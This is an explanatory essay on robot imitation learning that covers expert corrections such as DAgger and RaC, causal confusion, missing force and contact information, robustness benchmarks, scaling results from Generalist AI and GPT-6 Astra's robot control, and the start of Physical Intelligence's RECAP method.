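The lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues apply to learners that get no further help once the demonstrations are over. An older remedy is to bring the expert back. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, and it works as follows:

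1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the situations and the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert may choose some of the actions while the policy runs. According to the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the expert's average share across rounds must approach zero as the number of rounds grows, so that the situations in the dataset increasingly come from the policy itself.

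How much this helps with long tasks depends on what a single mistake costs. Foster and colleagues give DAgger's shortfall in reward as roughly proportional to

$$\mu\,T\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ counts the practice runs and $\mu$ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always put things right within a step or two, $\mu$ is small and the penalty grows in proportion to the length. If one slip can ruin everything, as when a robot drops an egg, $\mu$ can be as large as $T$ and the square returns.

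Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their conditions, no interactive method can beat plain copying for every class of policies. They do give an example where interaction helps for another reason. The expert's first move follows a complicated pattern, but a wrong first move is easy to correct. A learner with only demonstrations has to learn the pattern, while one that can consult the expert can learn the simple correction instead. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but a robot that grasps a shirt clumsily and then straightens it is doing something similar.

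Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on two video games, with a human expert for a racing game and a planning program for Super Mario Bros. Asking a person for the right action is more awkward with a robot arm, because an operator looking at a picture of a hanger caught on a collar would have to specify a precise movement without making it or seeing its effect.

The human-gated variant, HG-DAgger, avoids this by having a person take over, make the movement, and then hand control back to the policy. This is the usual form of correction for robots today, and Physical Intelligence uses it as one part of post-training π*0.6.

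### Backing out and trying again

In an ordinary takeover, the operator mostly continues the task from wherever the robot got stuck. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of takeover on a two-armed robot. When a failure looked imminent, the operator first moved the robot back to a position like those in the original demonstrations, then completed the subtask. With the shirt, the operator pulled the hanger back out of the collar before inserting it again. The episode ended once the subtask was complete, even if later subtasks remained.

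Backing out undoes progress, but it lets a policy try again. If each attempt succeeded 60 per cent of the time and the attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 94 per cent of the time. Hu and colleagues argue that backing out is also easier to learn than the task itself, because a shirt may lie on the table in many acceptable ways but counts as hung in very few. They ended the episode after a person took over because the later subtasks would otherwise start from situations that the person had helped to create, which the policy might never reach by itself.

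Hu and colleagues trained a separate network of 368 million parameters for each task, so the policy was not a VLA. They started with a round of full demonstrations. In each later round, they ran the latest policy, and an operator took over when necessary. They kept the whole run if the robot finished alone and only the operator's part otherwise, then retrained on all the data so far. They used the ordinary flow-matching loss throughout, so any improvement came from the data.

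The tasks were hanging a shirt, sealing a container with four tabs, and packing a burger into a takeaway box, and each policy had 60 trials per task. After training on 5 hours of data, the robot hung the shirt in 78.3 per cent of trials. Hu and colleagues compare this with ALOHA Unleashed, a 2024 system that reached 75 per cent on a similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, or about 89 hours by their estimate. They put the success rate of GR-3, a VLA with 4 billion parameters, at about 64 per cent after 116 hours of shirt-hanging demonstrations.

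These comparisons are between different laboratories and robots, and Hu and colleagues had to read GR-3's success rate off a diagram. Their own 78.3 per cent is 47 successes in 60, which is compatible with a true rate of about 66 to 87 per cent, so it is similar to the 75 per cent but not clearly better. The comparison on their own robot is more reliable, and in it the method needed at most half as much data as full demonstrations to hang shirts equally well. It also beat ordinary takeovers. A saving of half is therefore well supported, but the tenfold saving in the paper's headline depends on the other laboratories' figures. The budget also left out runs in which nobody had to intervene, although someone had to be ready to intervene during them.

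A simulated assembly task helps explain the gain. When operators took over without the rule about backing out, they spent three times as long pushing forward as backing out, and in later rounds ten times as long. With the rule, they spent roughly equal time on each. Ending the episode after the takeover also helped by itself. Ordinary demonstrations seem to contain little recovery behaviour. Hu and colleagues found a recovery in 3.68 per cent of the episodes they sampled from DROID, a widely used robot dataset.

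Hu and colleagues doubt that operators could get the same benefit by staging failures in advance, because each policy makes its own mistakes. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that an expert need never see the learner's mistakes. The size of the mistakes may partly explain the difference. Random noise can cover small deviations in every direction, but it is unlikely to produce the particular way one policy crumples a collar.

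### What corrections cannot supply

A correction records a person steering the robot, so a policy that copies corrections also copies that person's pace. Physical Intelligence points out that, in general, a policy trained by imitation is at best as good as its demonstrations. Teaching a robot to retry may even slow it down. In the simulated assembly task, the policies of Hu and colleagues took longer on successful runs than policies trained on full demonstrations or ordinary takeovers. The extra time is acceptable if the robot would otherwise drop a shirt, but less so on a packing line, where speed matters more.

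People also correct only what they notice, and often too late. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that makes espresso and struggles to insert the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee. The robot made its mistake earlier, when it grasped the handle at the wrong angle, but nothing looked wrong then. An operator who takes over at the machine teaches the robot to recover from a bad grasp but doesn't make the bad grasp less likely next time. Small hesitations and slightly loose grips may never prompt a takeover.

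Corrections need skilled people, and each one costs more as the robot improves. According to the newsletter Robotic Learning, an hour of high-quality teleoperation data cost about \$340 in early 2024 and about \$118 by early 2026. Suppose one person, at the 2026 rate, watches one robot repeat a one-minute task. If the robot fails one time in four, the person sees a failure about every four minutes, and each correction costs about \$8. If it fails one time in a hundred, each correction costs about \$200. Watching several robots at once would lower the cost but make subtle faults easier to miss.

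## What demonstrations do not show

Demonstrations leave out some information, so a policy could lack it even if it never drifted off course. They don't show why the operator acted, what a worse action would have led to or how hard the fingers pressed, and they contain only movements that the operator could make. These gaps appear whenever developers train by copying alone, in pre-training or fine-tuning. Practice on the robot would fill some of them, but others need a new sensor, different hardware or more varied pictures.

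### Cues that accompany the right action

A robot picking up a cup keeps its fingers open as it approaches, closes them once and opens them once at the end. At 50 commands a second, a ten-second recording contains 500 gripper commands and only two changes. A policy that receives its previous command as input can match the operator more than 99 per cent of the time by repeating that command, but a robot that did this would never pick anything up.

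A policy trained on demonstrations can base its action on something that accompanies the right action in the recordings but isn't the reason for it. Roboticists call this causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced the idea with the example of a network that learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking from the light, so on the road it brakes only if the light is already on. The same network drives well if it is trained with the dashboard masked.

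De Haan's team trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations of simple control tasks and Atari games. One network in each pair also saw the expert's previous action, which in Pong appeared as a small number on the screen. Both networks predicted the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the network without this cue approached the expert's score, while the network with it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the network with the cue predicted the expert's actions more accurately but played worse.

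Their remedy is to train one network that can act on any guess about which features of a scene matter to the expert. A scene with $n$ separate features allows $2^n$ such guesses. To choose among them, they either ask the expert about situations where the guesses disagree or run the resulting policies and see which earns the most reward. The second option is a training loop, because the outcomes of the policy's own actions determine which cue to use. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a special case, in which the policy repeats the previous action, and does so without letting the learner act at all. This is possible because the developers know in advance which cue to suppress.

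VLAs have similar problems with cues that their own actions don't affect. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks for a robot arm, with training data that showed one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right. When they swapped the views, a VLA trained by plain copying never completed the task it was told to do, and it scored 0.73 out of 1 for doing the other group's task instead. Training the model to predict features of the future scene that don't depend on the viewpoint cut that score to 0.05 and raised success to 58 per cent, with no practice by the robot.

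In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of substitution with instructions. A VLA called OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one on one set of tasks. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the recordings had always asked for the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task. Practising in the original scene would not have helped, since reaching for the soup always succeeds there. A robot's own attempts break the link between a cue and the right action if its actions change the cue, as with the previous gripper command. They don't change a camera angle or a familiar table, so developers have to vary those cues themselves.

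Corrections can introduce causal confusion too. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps a VLA's weights fixed and trains a small network to add a correction to the VLA's output. When an operator takes over, the training target is the operator's movement minus the VLA's command. If the VLA commands 5 millimetres to the right and the operator moves 2 to the left, the target is 7 to the left. A small network that sees the VLA's command can cancel it exactly, but must then predict the operator's whole movement from the images. Guo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, however much data there is, so they hide the VLA's command from the small network.

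### What a bad grasp leads to

Suppose a robot has to pick up a hammer. The grip holds if the fingers land between 2 centimetres behind the operators' usual spot and 6 centimetres in front of it. Otherwise, the hammer tips out. Operators miss their spot by only about half a centimetre, so every recording succeeds. The policy learns to aim for the same spot, but its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, so it drops the hammer about 16 per cent of the time. Aiming 2 centimetres further forward would reduce that to about 5 per cent.

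The recordings can't show where a grip starts to fail, because no operator gripped near either edge of the range that works. Another robot's failures would show where those edges are. But the best place to aim also depends on how far this policy tends to miss, and only its own attempts reveal that. This gap therefore comes from the lack of a training loop in which the policy learns from the results of its own actions.

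The imitation loss adds to the problem because it doesn't give more weight to the errors that matter. Guo and colleagues point out that a task such as putting a peg in a hole needs high precision only while the robot lines up the peg. The loss penalizes a millimetre error in mid-air as much as one at the hole. Guo and colleagues say current models typically fail at the moment of contact, when a plug lands beside its socket or the fingers close too soon.

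A VLA might already have learned what actions lead to during its earlier training on web pictures and text. In *ActionEQA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 34 vision-language models, the kind of model VLAs are built from, on about 8,800 multiple-choice questions from real robot recordings. Three of the six question types show a picture and an action and ask which of four pictures comes next. The other three show the pictures before and after and ask which action came between them. The action may be a goal such as "close the microwave", a described motion such as a turn about one axis, or seven numbers like those that RT-2 outputs.

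On ActionEQA, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 58.4 per cent right overall, while people got 95.6 per cent. It scored 53.2 per cent when it had to predict the outcome and 63.7 per cent when it had to infer the action. Across all 34 models, scores were on average 4.3 points higher for inferring actions than for predicting outcomes. *ENACT* (2025), a test with 8,972 questions from simulated household activities, also found that models inferred actions better than they predicted outcomes. In ActionEQA, the models did worst on described motions, especially rotations, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.4 per cent.

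These results only partly support the critics. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none had learned to control a robot. Some wrong answers in ActionEQA are the right seven numbers with a sign flipped or the values moved to other axes, so a model may be able to rule them out without using the pictures. Most importantly, the recordings come from datasets of robots doing tasks, so the questions mainly concern the normal result of an action. A model could answer all of them correctly and still fail to predict how a hammer tips out of a poor grip.

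### Force, friction and weight

Two fingers can lift a glass only if each presses on it hard enough:

$$N\ge\frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where $N$ is the force from each finger, $m$ the mass of the glass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ the coefficient of friction between finger and glass. For a 300-gram glass, each finger needs about 2.9 newtons if the glass is dry and $\mu$ is 0.5, but about 7.4 newtons if it is wet and $\mu$ is 0.2. The wet glass looks much like the dry one. The gripper's opening doesn't help either, because the fingers stop at the same place however hard they press. An operator can get round this by squeezing everything firmly, which works for a glass but not for a ripe peach.

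Other tasks hide the important quantity in a similar way:

- In insertion, a plug that touches the rim of its socket looks nearly the same under a light push as under a hard one, but the direction of the resisting force tells a person which way to shift it.
- With cloth, a gripper that has pinched two layers looks much like one that has pinched a single layer.
- With liquids, the weight of an opaque kettle tells a person how much is left to pour.

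Some robots already measure part of what demonstrations don't show. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists joint torque and gripper force among the signals that a robot's own sensors can supply, but many models don't receive them. *CogACT2*, a compact VLA that Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained on about 9,800 hours of robot demonstrations, receives camera images, hand positions and how far the grippers are open, but no forces. Liang's team also turns still photographs into extra training examples by calculating how a virtual robot would reach the objects in them. They note that these examples can't replace the contact information in real recordings.

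Simulation gives a rough idea of how much weight and friction matter. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied 22 kinds of disturbance to seven VLAs on LIBERO tasks. Changing the objects' mass and friction by up to a factor of two either way was among the mildest, leaving the models with about 70 per cent of their normal success on average. Covering part of the camera image left them with 33 per cent, and delaying the robot's movements by one to five steps left 48 per cent. But most LIBERO tasks involve picking things up and putting them down, where a firm grip tolerates a wide range of weights, so we can infer little from this result about tasks with plugs or peaches.

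Practice can only partly make up for a missing sensor. A robot that drops wet glasses can learn to squeeze all glasses harder, just as the robot with the opaque mugs could learn to lift them all slowly. It can also learn to reveal hidden quantities, for example by raising a glass a centimetre and watching whether it slips before lifting it further. That only works if the slip is slow enough to see and the glass survives it. When there is little room for error, a touch sensor would help more than another thousand attempts.

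A sensor helps only if the policy uses it, and evidence conflicts on whether policies use the robot's reported hand position. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) added errors of up to 5 centimetres to the position reported to the VLA, and success hardly changed. With OpenVLA-OFT, completely corrupting that reading made no difference on one set of tasks, which suggests that the model located the arm by sight. In *LIBERO-MOR*, however, errors of similar size cut the models' success to 39 per cent of its normal level. One possible explanation is that these errors also reached the controller that moves the arm. When Cui and colleagues fed a 2-centimetre error to the controller, success dropped from 96 to 47 per cent.

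### The operator's hands and speed

Liang and colleagues also taught a robot with human-like hands to pick up a playing card. The index finger presses the card's edge to tilt it, the thumb pinches it, and the hand puts it in a box. The 936 training demonstrations total 1.1 hours, or roughly four seconds per card. A policy that copies them well will take about four seconds too, while a card dealer handles several cards in that time.

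Running the robot faster than its operators moved it isn't a simple solution, because a change of speed alters how the arm and the objects respond, and the recordings show those responses at only one speed. Cui and colleagues took VLAs trained at 20 commands a second and ran them at rates from 5 to 100. On average over those rates, success fell from 97 to 85 per cent for π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, and from 97 to 42 per cent for Cosmos Policy, which its developers built from a video model.

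Practice could let a robot do better than its operators managed by remote control, because a reward for finishing sooner doesn't depend on their performance. It can't make the motors stronger or add fingers to the gripper. Recordings of people using their own hands also avoid the limits of remote control. Liang and colleagues include such videos in pre-training, with the positions of 15 finger joints in each hand. However, the videos don't show how hard the fingers press, and a movement that suits a human hand may not suit the robot's.

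### Tests with a moved camera or a misaligned arm

Several benchmarks test how well VLAs perform in conditions absent from their demonstrations. Fei and colleagues varied seven things in LIBERO, including the camera's viewpoint, the lighting and the arm's starting position. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97 per cent to 60 when they changed the viewpoint and to 37 when they changed the starting position. Changing the starting position cut π0's rate from 94 per cent to 7.

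They then fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful recordings from varied scenes and tested it on the full benchmark. Success with changed viewpoints rose from 56 to 93 per cent, so a lack of visual variety had caused most of that weakness. Success with changed starting positions rose only from 22 to 30 per cent. The VLA that Tan and colleagues had refined through practice scored 68 per cent overall, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT's 70 per cent. Practice seems to have added no robustness, probably because it took place in the ordinary scenes.

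Newer models do far better on this benchmark. CogACT2 reached 94.6 per cent, though only 63.2 per cent on LIBERO-Pro, another altered version of LIBERO. In tests by Guo and colleagues, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra reached 99.6 per cent on selected LIBERO-Plus tasks with only a well-designed prompt. Failures caused by moved cameras and new lighting are therefore poor evidence that robots need to learn from their own actions.

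Faults in the robot itself are better evidence. Cui and colleagues altered only the hardware and its set-up, in eleven ways and at five levels of severity. Average success across eight VLAs fell from 93 per cent to 77 at the middle level and 51 at the highest. Their comparison of OpenVLA-OFT with the version that Fei and colleagues had trained on varied scenes separates visual faults from the rest. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over the five levels:

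| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | Version trained on varied scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| Scene camera in a new position | 59.0 | 78.7 |
| Scene camera turned | 70.1 | 86.7 |
| Camera and arm misaligned, so movements go off at an angle | 67.3 | 66.3 |
| Commands run at the wrong rate | 66.1 | 65.3 |
| Robot's base moved | 58.9 | 60.8 |

Varied pictures helped when the camera moved, but not when the arm moved at an angle to the commanded direction, because the picture for any given position of the arm and objects stays the same. The fault shows only in where the arm goes after a command. This is information about consequences, but a robot may not need to practise to cope without it. X-VLA, a model that outputs target positions instead of displacements, scored 96.8 per cent with a misaligned arm and 97.6 per cent without, perhaps because the arm can keep correcting towards a fixed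 target. A technician could also recalibrate the camera.

None of these benchmarks lets a VLA practise on the altered robot. The closest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, whose operators corrected the robot while it worked. On selected tasks from LIBERO-Plus and another simulated benchmark, success rose by 19 to 36 percentage points. On a real robot inserting a plug into a socket, two hours of human data raised π0.5's success rate from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent. That beat both HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL, which combines human takeovers with reinforcement learning on the robot. The gain shows that much of the trouble with the socket was not due to a missing sensor, although the robot still failed nearly half the time.

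## The case that more and better demonstrations are enough

Several weaknesses found in the tests above shrank once developers added the right data, such as recordings of varied scenes or human corrections. A roboticist could reasonably conclude that a failing robot simply lacks data.

The strong version of this view is that demonstrations are enough for both pre-training and post-training. If a large model copies enough people doing enough different things, few situations will be new to it. The recordings can include fumbles and recoveries, so the model also learns what to do when something goes wrong. Where it still fails, developers record a person handling that situation and train the model again, without ever having to score the robot's own attempts.

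### Why developers like copying

Language models are the precedent for this argument. According to Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, researchers kept training models to predict the next word from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and beyond, but made the models larger and used more text from the web. This worked because almost every new page contained something the model had not seen. Homes and workshops might supply the same variety for robots if someone records enough of them.

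Copying is also fast. Generalist AI's software processes 6.85 years of recorded handling in a day of training. A robot that practises gains only one day of experience per day, and it may break things or need a person to put them back. Chen and colleagues, who think copying won't be enough, grant that it spares developers from designing a training scheme for every task. Recordings also stay useful because newer models can train on them, whereas a log of one model's mistakes is less useful to a successor that makes different ones.

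Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a routine that recurred among the companies using its models. They collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use its failures to decide what to record next. One customer, Almond, followed this routine for four days and obtained a model with which its robot smooths the rough edges off parts for its own assembly.

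This routine contains a slow feedback loop, since a person watches the robot act and uses the outcome to shape the next training set. The person has to notice what went wrong, but the model doesn't have to train on the failed attempt. "More and better demonstrations" therefore often means demonstrations that people chose after watching the robot fail.

### Half a million hours from Generalist AI

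Generalist AI, which describes its robotics dataset as the world's largest, has taken this idea furthest. It pre-trains its models on recordings of people wearing inexpensive devices as they work, and introduces robots only in post-training.

To measure the effect of scale on GEN-0, the company took versions of the model that had pre-trained on different amounts of data and fine-tuned each on the same 16 sets of tasks. It then compared the models' predicted movements with the recorded ones. More pre-training data lowered the error on all 16 sets, and the error followed a power law:

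$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error, $D$ is the number of recorded movement sequences in pre-training, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results. Under a power law, more data always reduces the error, but the amount needed can become very large. Halving the error takes four times as much data if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and about a thousand times as much if it is 0.1. The model also has to be large enough. A version with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while versions with 6 and 7 billion kept improving with more data.

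The simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues showed that prediction error is a doubtful measure of a robot's performance. Generalist AI therefore also tested its models on real robots in blind comparisons, and the models succeeded more often when they had more pre-training data. This is better evidence than the power law, although it comes from the company that sells the models.

GEN-1, the successor, is far more reliable. The company gives these success rates, in per cent:

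| Task | No pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |

Each GEN-1 result needed only about an hour of robot data. Generalist AI also showed GEN-1 packing 100 phones in a row without intervention. A robot that failed on 3 per cent of phones would still do this about one time in twenty. A run of 1,800 blocks is stronger evidence of reliability, though on an easier task. The company says that not every task it has tried reaches 99 per cent success.

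Not all of this improvement can be credited to copying. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, the pre-training data roughly doubled and the average failure rate fell from 36 per cent to 1 per cent. If failures followed a power law with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the data would have cut them by about 30 per cent, but they fell by 97 per cent. Generalist AI lists better pre-training methods, more compute, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model among the changes, and does not separate their contributions. It also says that learning from experience helped GEN-1 work faster than its demonstrators. The only gain in the table that is clearly due to copying is the rise in the average success rate from 19 per cent with no pre-training to 64 per cent with GEN-0.

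Generalist says its newest model, GEN-1.5, can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration held in its context, without changing its weights.

### New tasks and new arms

*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, from the Toyota Research Institute, is easier to interpret because it involved no reinforcement learning. Lin, Arora and colleagues started with 523 hours of demonstrations covering 403 tasks. They trained VLAs on these alone or together with other data, including 1,150 hours of demonstrations from other robots, 2,271 hours of first-person video, and 50 million image-text pairs. They compared 89 policies in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones.

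The extra material made no detectable difference on the 13 simulated tasks that the policies had trained on. Each policy made 50 attempts per task, or 650 in all, so the test could have missed a gain of up to about five percentage points. The extra material did help on eight new tasks. With all the useful kinds combined, the VLA succeeded 72.6 per cent of the time, which Lin and colleagues report as a 36.4 per cent improvement over the version without them. These tasks required a new skill or a new combination of steps, but the objects and surroundings were familiar.

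The most useful additions were pictures paired with text, including written descriptions of the movements in robot recordings and human videos. Many of these examples aren't demonstrations in the usual sense, and they don't show the consequences of the robot's own actions. So for unfamiliar tasks, varied data was enough without practice, at least up to a success rate of about 70 per cent.

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned their best model on three long jobs, such as packing items into a string bag, with 200 demonstrations of each. The jobs averaged 13 steps and 93 seconds, and the robot completed 90.2 per cent of the work on average. Weaker models failed mostly through imprecision, for example by misaligning a bottle cap, while the best model performed the same movements accurately. This counts against the idea that robots can learn precise contact only by practising. However, the score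 gives credit for partly finished jobs. If the steps counted equally, a robot that always completed 12 of 13 steps would score 92 per cent without finishing any job.

Skills learned by copying can also transfer to unfamiliar robots. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues trained a VLA to describe its movements in ordinary words, such as "move forward 3 cm", while a separate part of the network learned to generate the continuous movements. The training descriptions come automatically from the recorded motions. Most earlier VLAs learned arbitrary codes for movements instead, which the team argues damages what the underlying vision-language model already knows. Without fine-tuning, their VLA succeeded more than half the time on single-arm robots absent from its training data, about twice the rate of the best earlier models. That breadth is impressive, but a robot that fails nearly half the time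 is not reliable enough for practical work.

### GPT-6 Astra on a robot arm

In September 2026, people began connecting robots to Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents chiefly as a model for using computers, writing software and doing science. Earlier language models mostly gave high-level instructions that a robotics model had to carry out. Astra specifies the positions to which the gripper should move (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*), and ordinary control software turns those positions into joint angles. For a time, Astra led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of π0.5.

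The results improved quickly. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tests models on a real two-armed robot with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6 per cent and its successor, two months later, 41.2 per cent. The successor also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an Nvidia study in which a system running GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8 per cent of the time in simulation, against 51.0 per cent for specialised robot models.

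GPT-6 Astra does much worse at tasks that need precise contact. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that it put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The model is also slow. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that one decision took 18.56 seconds, and that one test of putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost \$55. The article compares this with a BMW production line that allows 37 seconds to load a part, slightly less than Astra needs for two decisions. Astra may be more useful for now as a supervisor. When it chose among movements proposed by a VLA, success rose from 5.83 to 25.83 per cent without retraining.

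Astra may have had robot training, although it is often described as controlling robots without any. Vedder writes that OpenAI pre-trained it on first-person video and teleoperation data. If so, Astra had already learned to copy people steering robots, even though it needed no fine-tuning for a particular robot. OpenAI also says Astra's training included reinforcement learning. Astra's success is therefore good evidence for large, general training, but it does little to show that copying alone is enough.

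In some demonstrations, the model also learns from its attempts without changing its weights. When Astra painted the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap arm, it reviewed camera images of each attempt and adjusted its strokes in the next. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) turns this into a benchmark. A model practises each task five times on a simulated humanoid, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes.

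OpenAI changed its approach to robotics in response to Astra. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that in November the company disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers to its main research group. The company told Shao that at the start of the year its researchers had expected to build on video models such as Sora, but changed course when general models turned out to work on robots directly. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, so the reorganisation is weaker evidence about robots than it might seem.

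### The claim that robot data stops helping

In contrast, Chen and colleagues claim that success levels off as robot data and model size grow. They cite several models, including RDT-1B and Octo, that were trained on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of recordings from many laboratories. They add that work on controlling many types of robot with one policy found no power law either. They suspect that models trained this way memorise their recordings, and point out that a model never trained on failures cannot learn to correct itself.

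The models they name date from 2024, and most of the evidence comes from one collection, Open X-Embodiment. It covers only a few dozen types of robot, and Zha and colleagues had to convert its rotations to a common convention before training on public data. Their model, trained largely on the same collection, performed better as it grew once they described the movements in words. The levelling-off may therefore come more from how developers used those recordings than from copying. Model size may also matter, since RDT-1B has about a billion parameters, the size at which GEN-0 stopped improving, although GEN-0 had far more training data.

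The plateau claim now looks out of date as a general statement about robots. GEN-0's power law has replaced it, but this result is less solid than a law of nature because it describes prediction error on one company's private data. The complaint about failures is harder to dismiss, because more successful demonstrations don't address it.

### What language models needed after imitation

Critics of imitation learning can accept the comparison with language models and use it to argue that demonstrations aren't enough. Language models learned mainly by imitation at first. Vedder describes how laboratories filtered the web text, then paid people to write expert examples, and from about 2024 turned to reinforcement learning, which he says now uses most of the computing power in training.

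He attributes the change to a fault in the objective. When a model hasn't learned the answer to a question, a confident guess usually resembles the correct answer more closely than "I don't know" does. The guess therefore gets a lower loss, and the model learns to guess confidently. Chat models also learned to rely on earlier statements in a conversation, so they treated their own wrong answers as evidence, which is a form of causal confusion. Reinforcement learning scores the whole attempt. A model that asserts something false and can't recover gets a poor score, so training favours models that check and correct themselves.

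Similarly, the robot policy that pushes a hanger forward after the hanger's tip has caught on the collar is producing what usually comes next in the recordings. Vedder expects imitation followed by supervised fine-tuning to fall short for robots too, and proposes reinforcement learning in simulation.

Language models still owe most of their breadth to copying. Generalist AI, comparing its own models with the GPT series, notes that GPT-3 was already good enough to write advertising copy. The company is betting on scale, but it doesn't treat reinforcement learning as a rival. It used reinforcement learning in GEN-1 and also considers it when comparing pre-training datasets. Some datasets produce models that predict people's movements less accurately but keep several distinct ways of acting, which the company thinks can help when the model later learns from rewards.

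### Breadth and the last few per cent

The case for scale is strongest where a robot has to act reasonably in a situation it hasn't seen. Generalist AI's half a million hours of data cover millions of activities, so the average activity gets half an hour or less. The model has to rely on what it learned from related activities, and the results on new tasks and new robot arms suggest that large models do this well.

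Rare problems are harder to capture in demonstrations. Suppose a half-minute task goes wrong in a particular way once in a thousand attempts. Half an hour of recordings contains 60 attempts and has about a 6 per cent chance of including the problem. Collecting 50 examples during ordinary work would take about 50,000 attempts, or more than 400 hours, and that assumes operators run into the same problem as the robot. Someone could stage the problem, but only after finding out that it happens, and the quickest way to find out is to let the robot run.

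How much the remaining failures matter depends on the job. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, or about 300 an hour, so at a 99 per cent success rate it would spoil about three an hour. A household might put up with that, but a packing line might need someone standing by.

Copying demonstrations can be enough to reach high success rates on some tasks. Generalist AI fine-tuned GEN-0 only on demonstrations, and it reached up to 99 per cent on certain tasks when the company used all of its task recordings, which total more than 550 hours. GEN-1 reached that level with about one hour of robot data per task and training that included reinforcement learning. The tasks and pre-training differ, so comparing the two results does not show how much practice helps. A cleaner comparison would start from one model and give it either more demonstrations or its own attempts. Physical Intelligence did roughly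 this with π*0.6, and practice beat fine-tuning on demonstrations.

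## Training a robot model on its own attempts: π*0.6

Physical Intelligence trained π*0.6 partly on its robots' own attempts at folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. The company announced the model in November 2025 and presented a revised paper at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS) in July 2026. The training method, RECAP, is short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". It uses reinforcement learning in both pre-training and post-training, but uses the model's own attempts only in post-training.

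### Credit assignment

A robot that grips the portafilter at a bad angle does not fail until it reaches the espresso machine. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which actions deserve the credit or blame for an outcome. It is hard for robots because an attempt can contain thousands of commands, and in RECAP a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure only once, at the end.

RECAP turns that verdict into a reward for every step:

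$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the attempt ends in success at step } t\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if it ends in failure at step } t\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

Here $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large penalty. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the attempt. In a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps left, so at 50 commands a second, a robot four seconds from finishing has a return of −200. In a failed attempt, the return is lower by $C_{\text{fail}}$. The return therefore rewards both success and speed, and nothing in the formula is specific to tasks involving coffee or cardboard.

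To judge each step of an attempt from its final result, RECAP trains a value function, a network that predicts the return from the current camera images and the instruction, much as a chess model might estimate the chance of winning from the position on the board. The value function has the same design as the VLA but uses a smaller vision-language model, with 670 million parameters. It learns from recorded attempts with known returns. The developers scale these returns by the task's maximum length so that every prediction lies between −1 and 0, but plain step counts are easier to follow.

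The predictions describe the performance of whoever produced the recordings, at first people and later both people and earlier versions of the policy. Ignoring the risk of failure, a value of −200 means that they would typically need about 200 more steps to finish the task.

The advantage of an action compares what happened with what the value function expected:

$$A(o_t,a_t)=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

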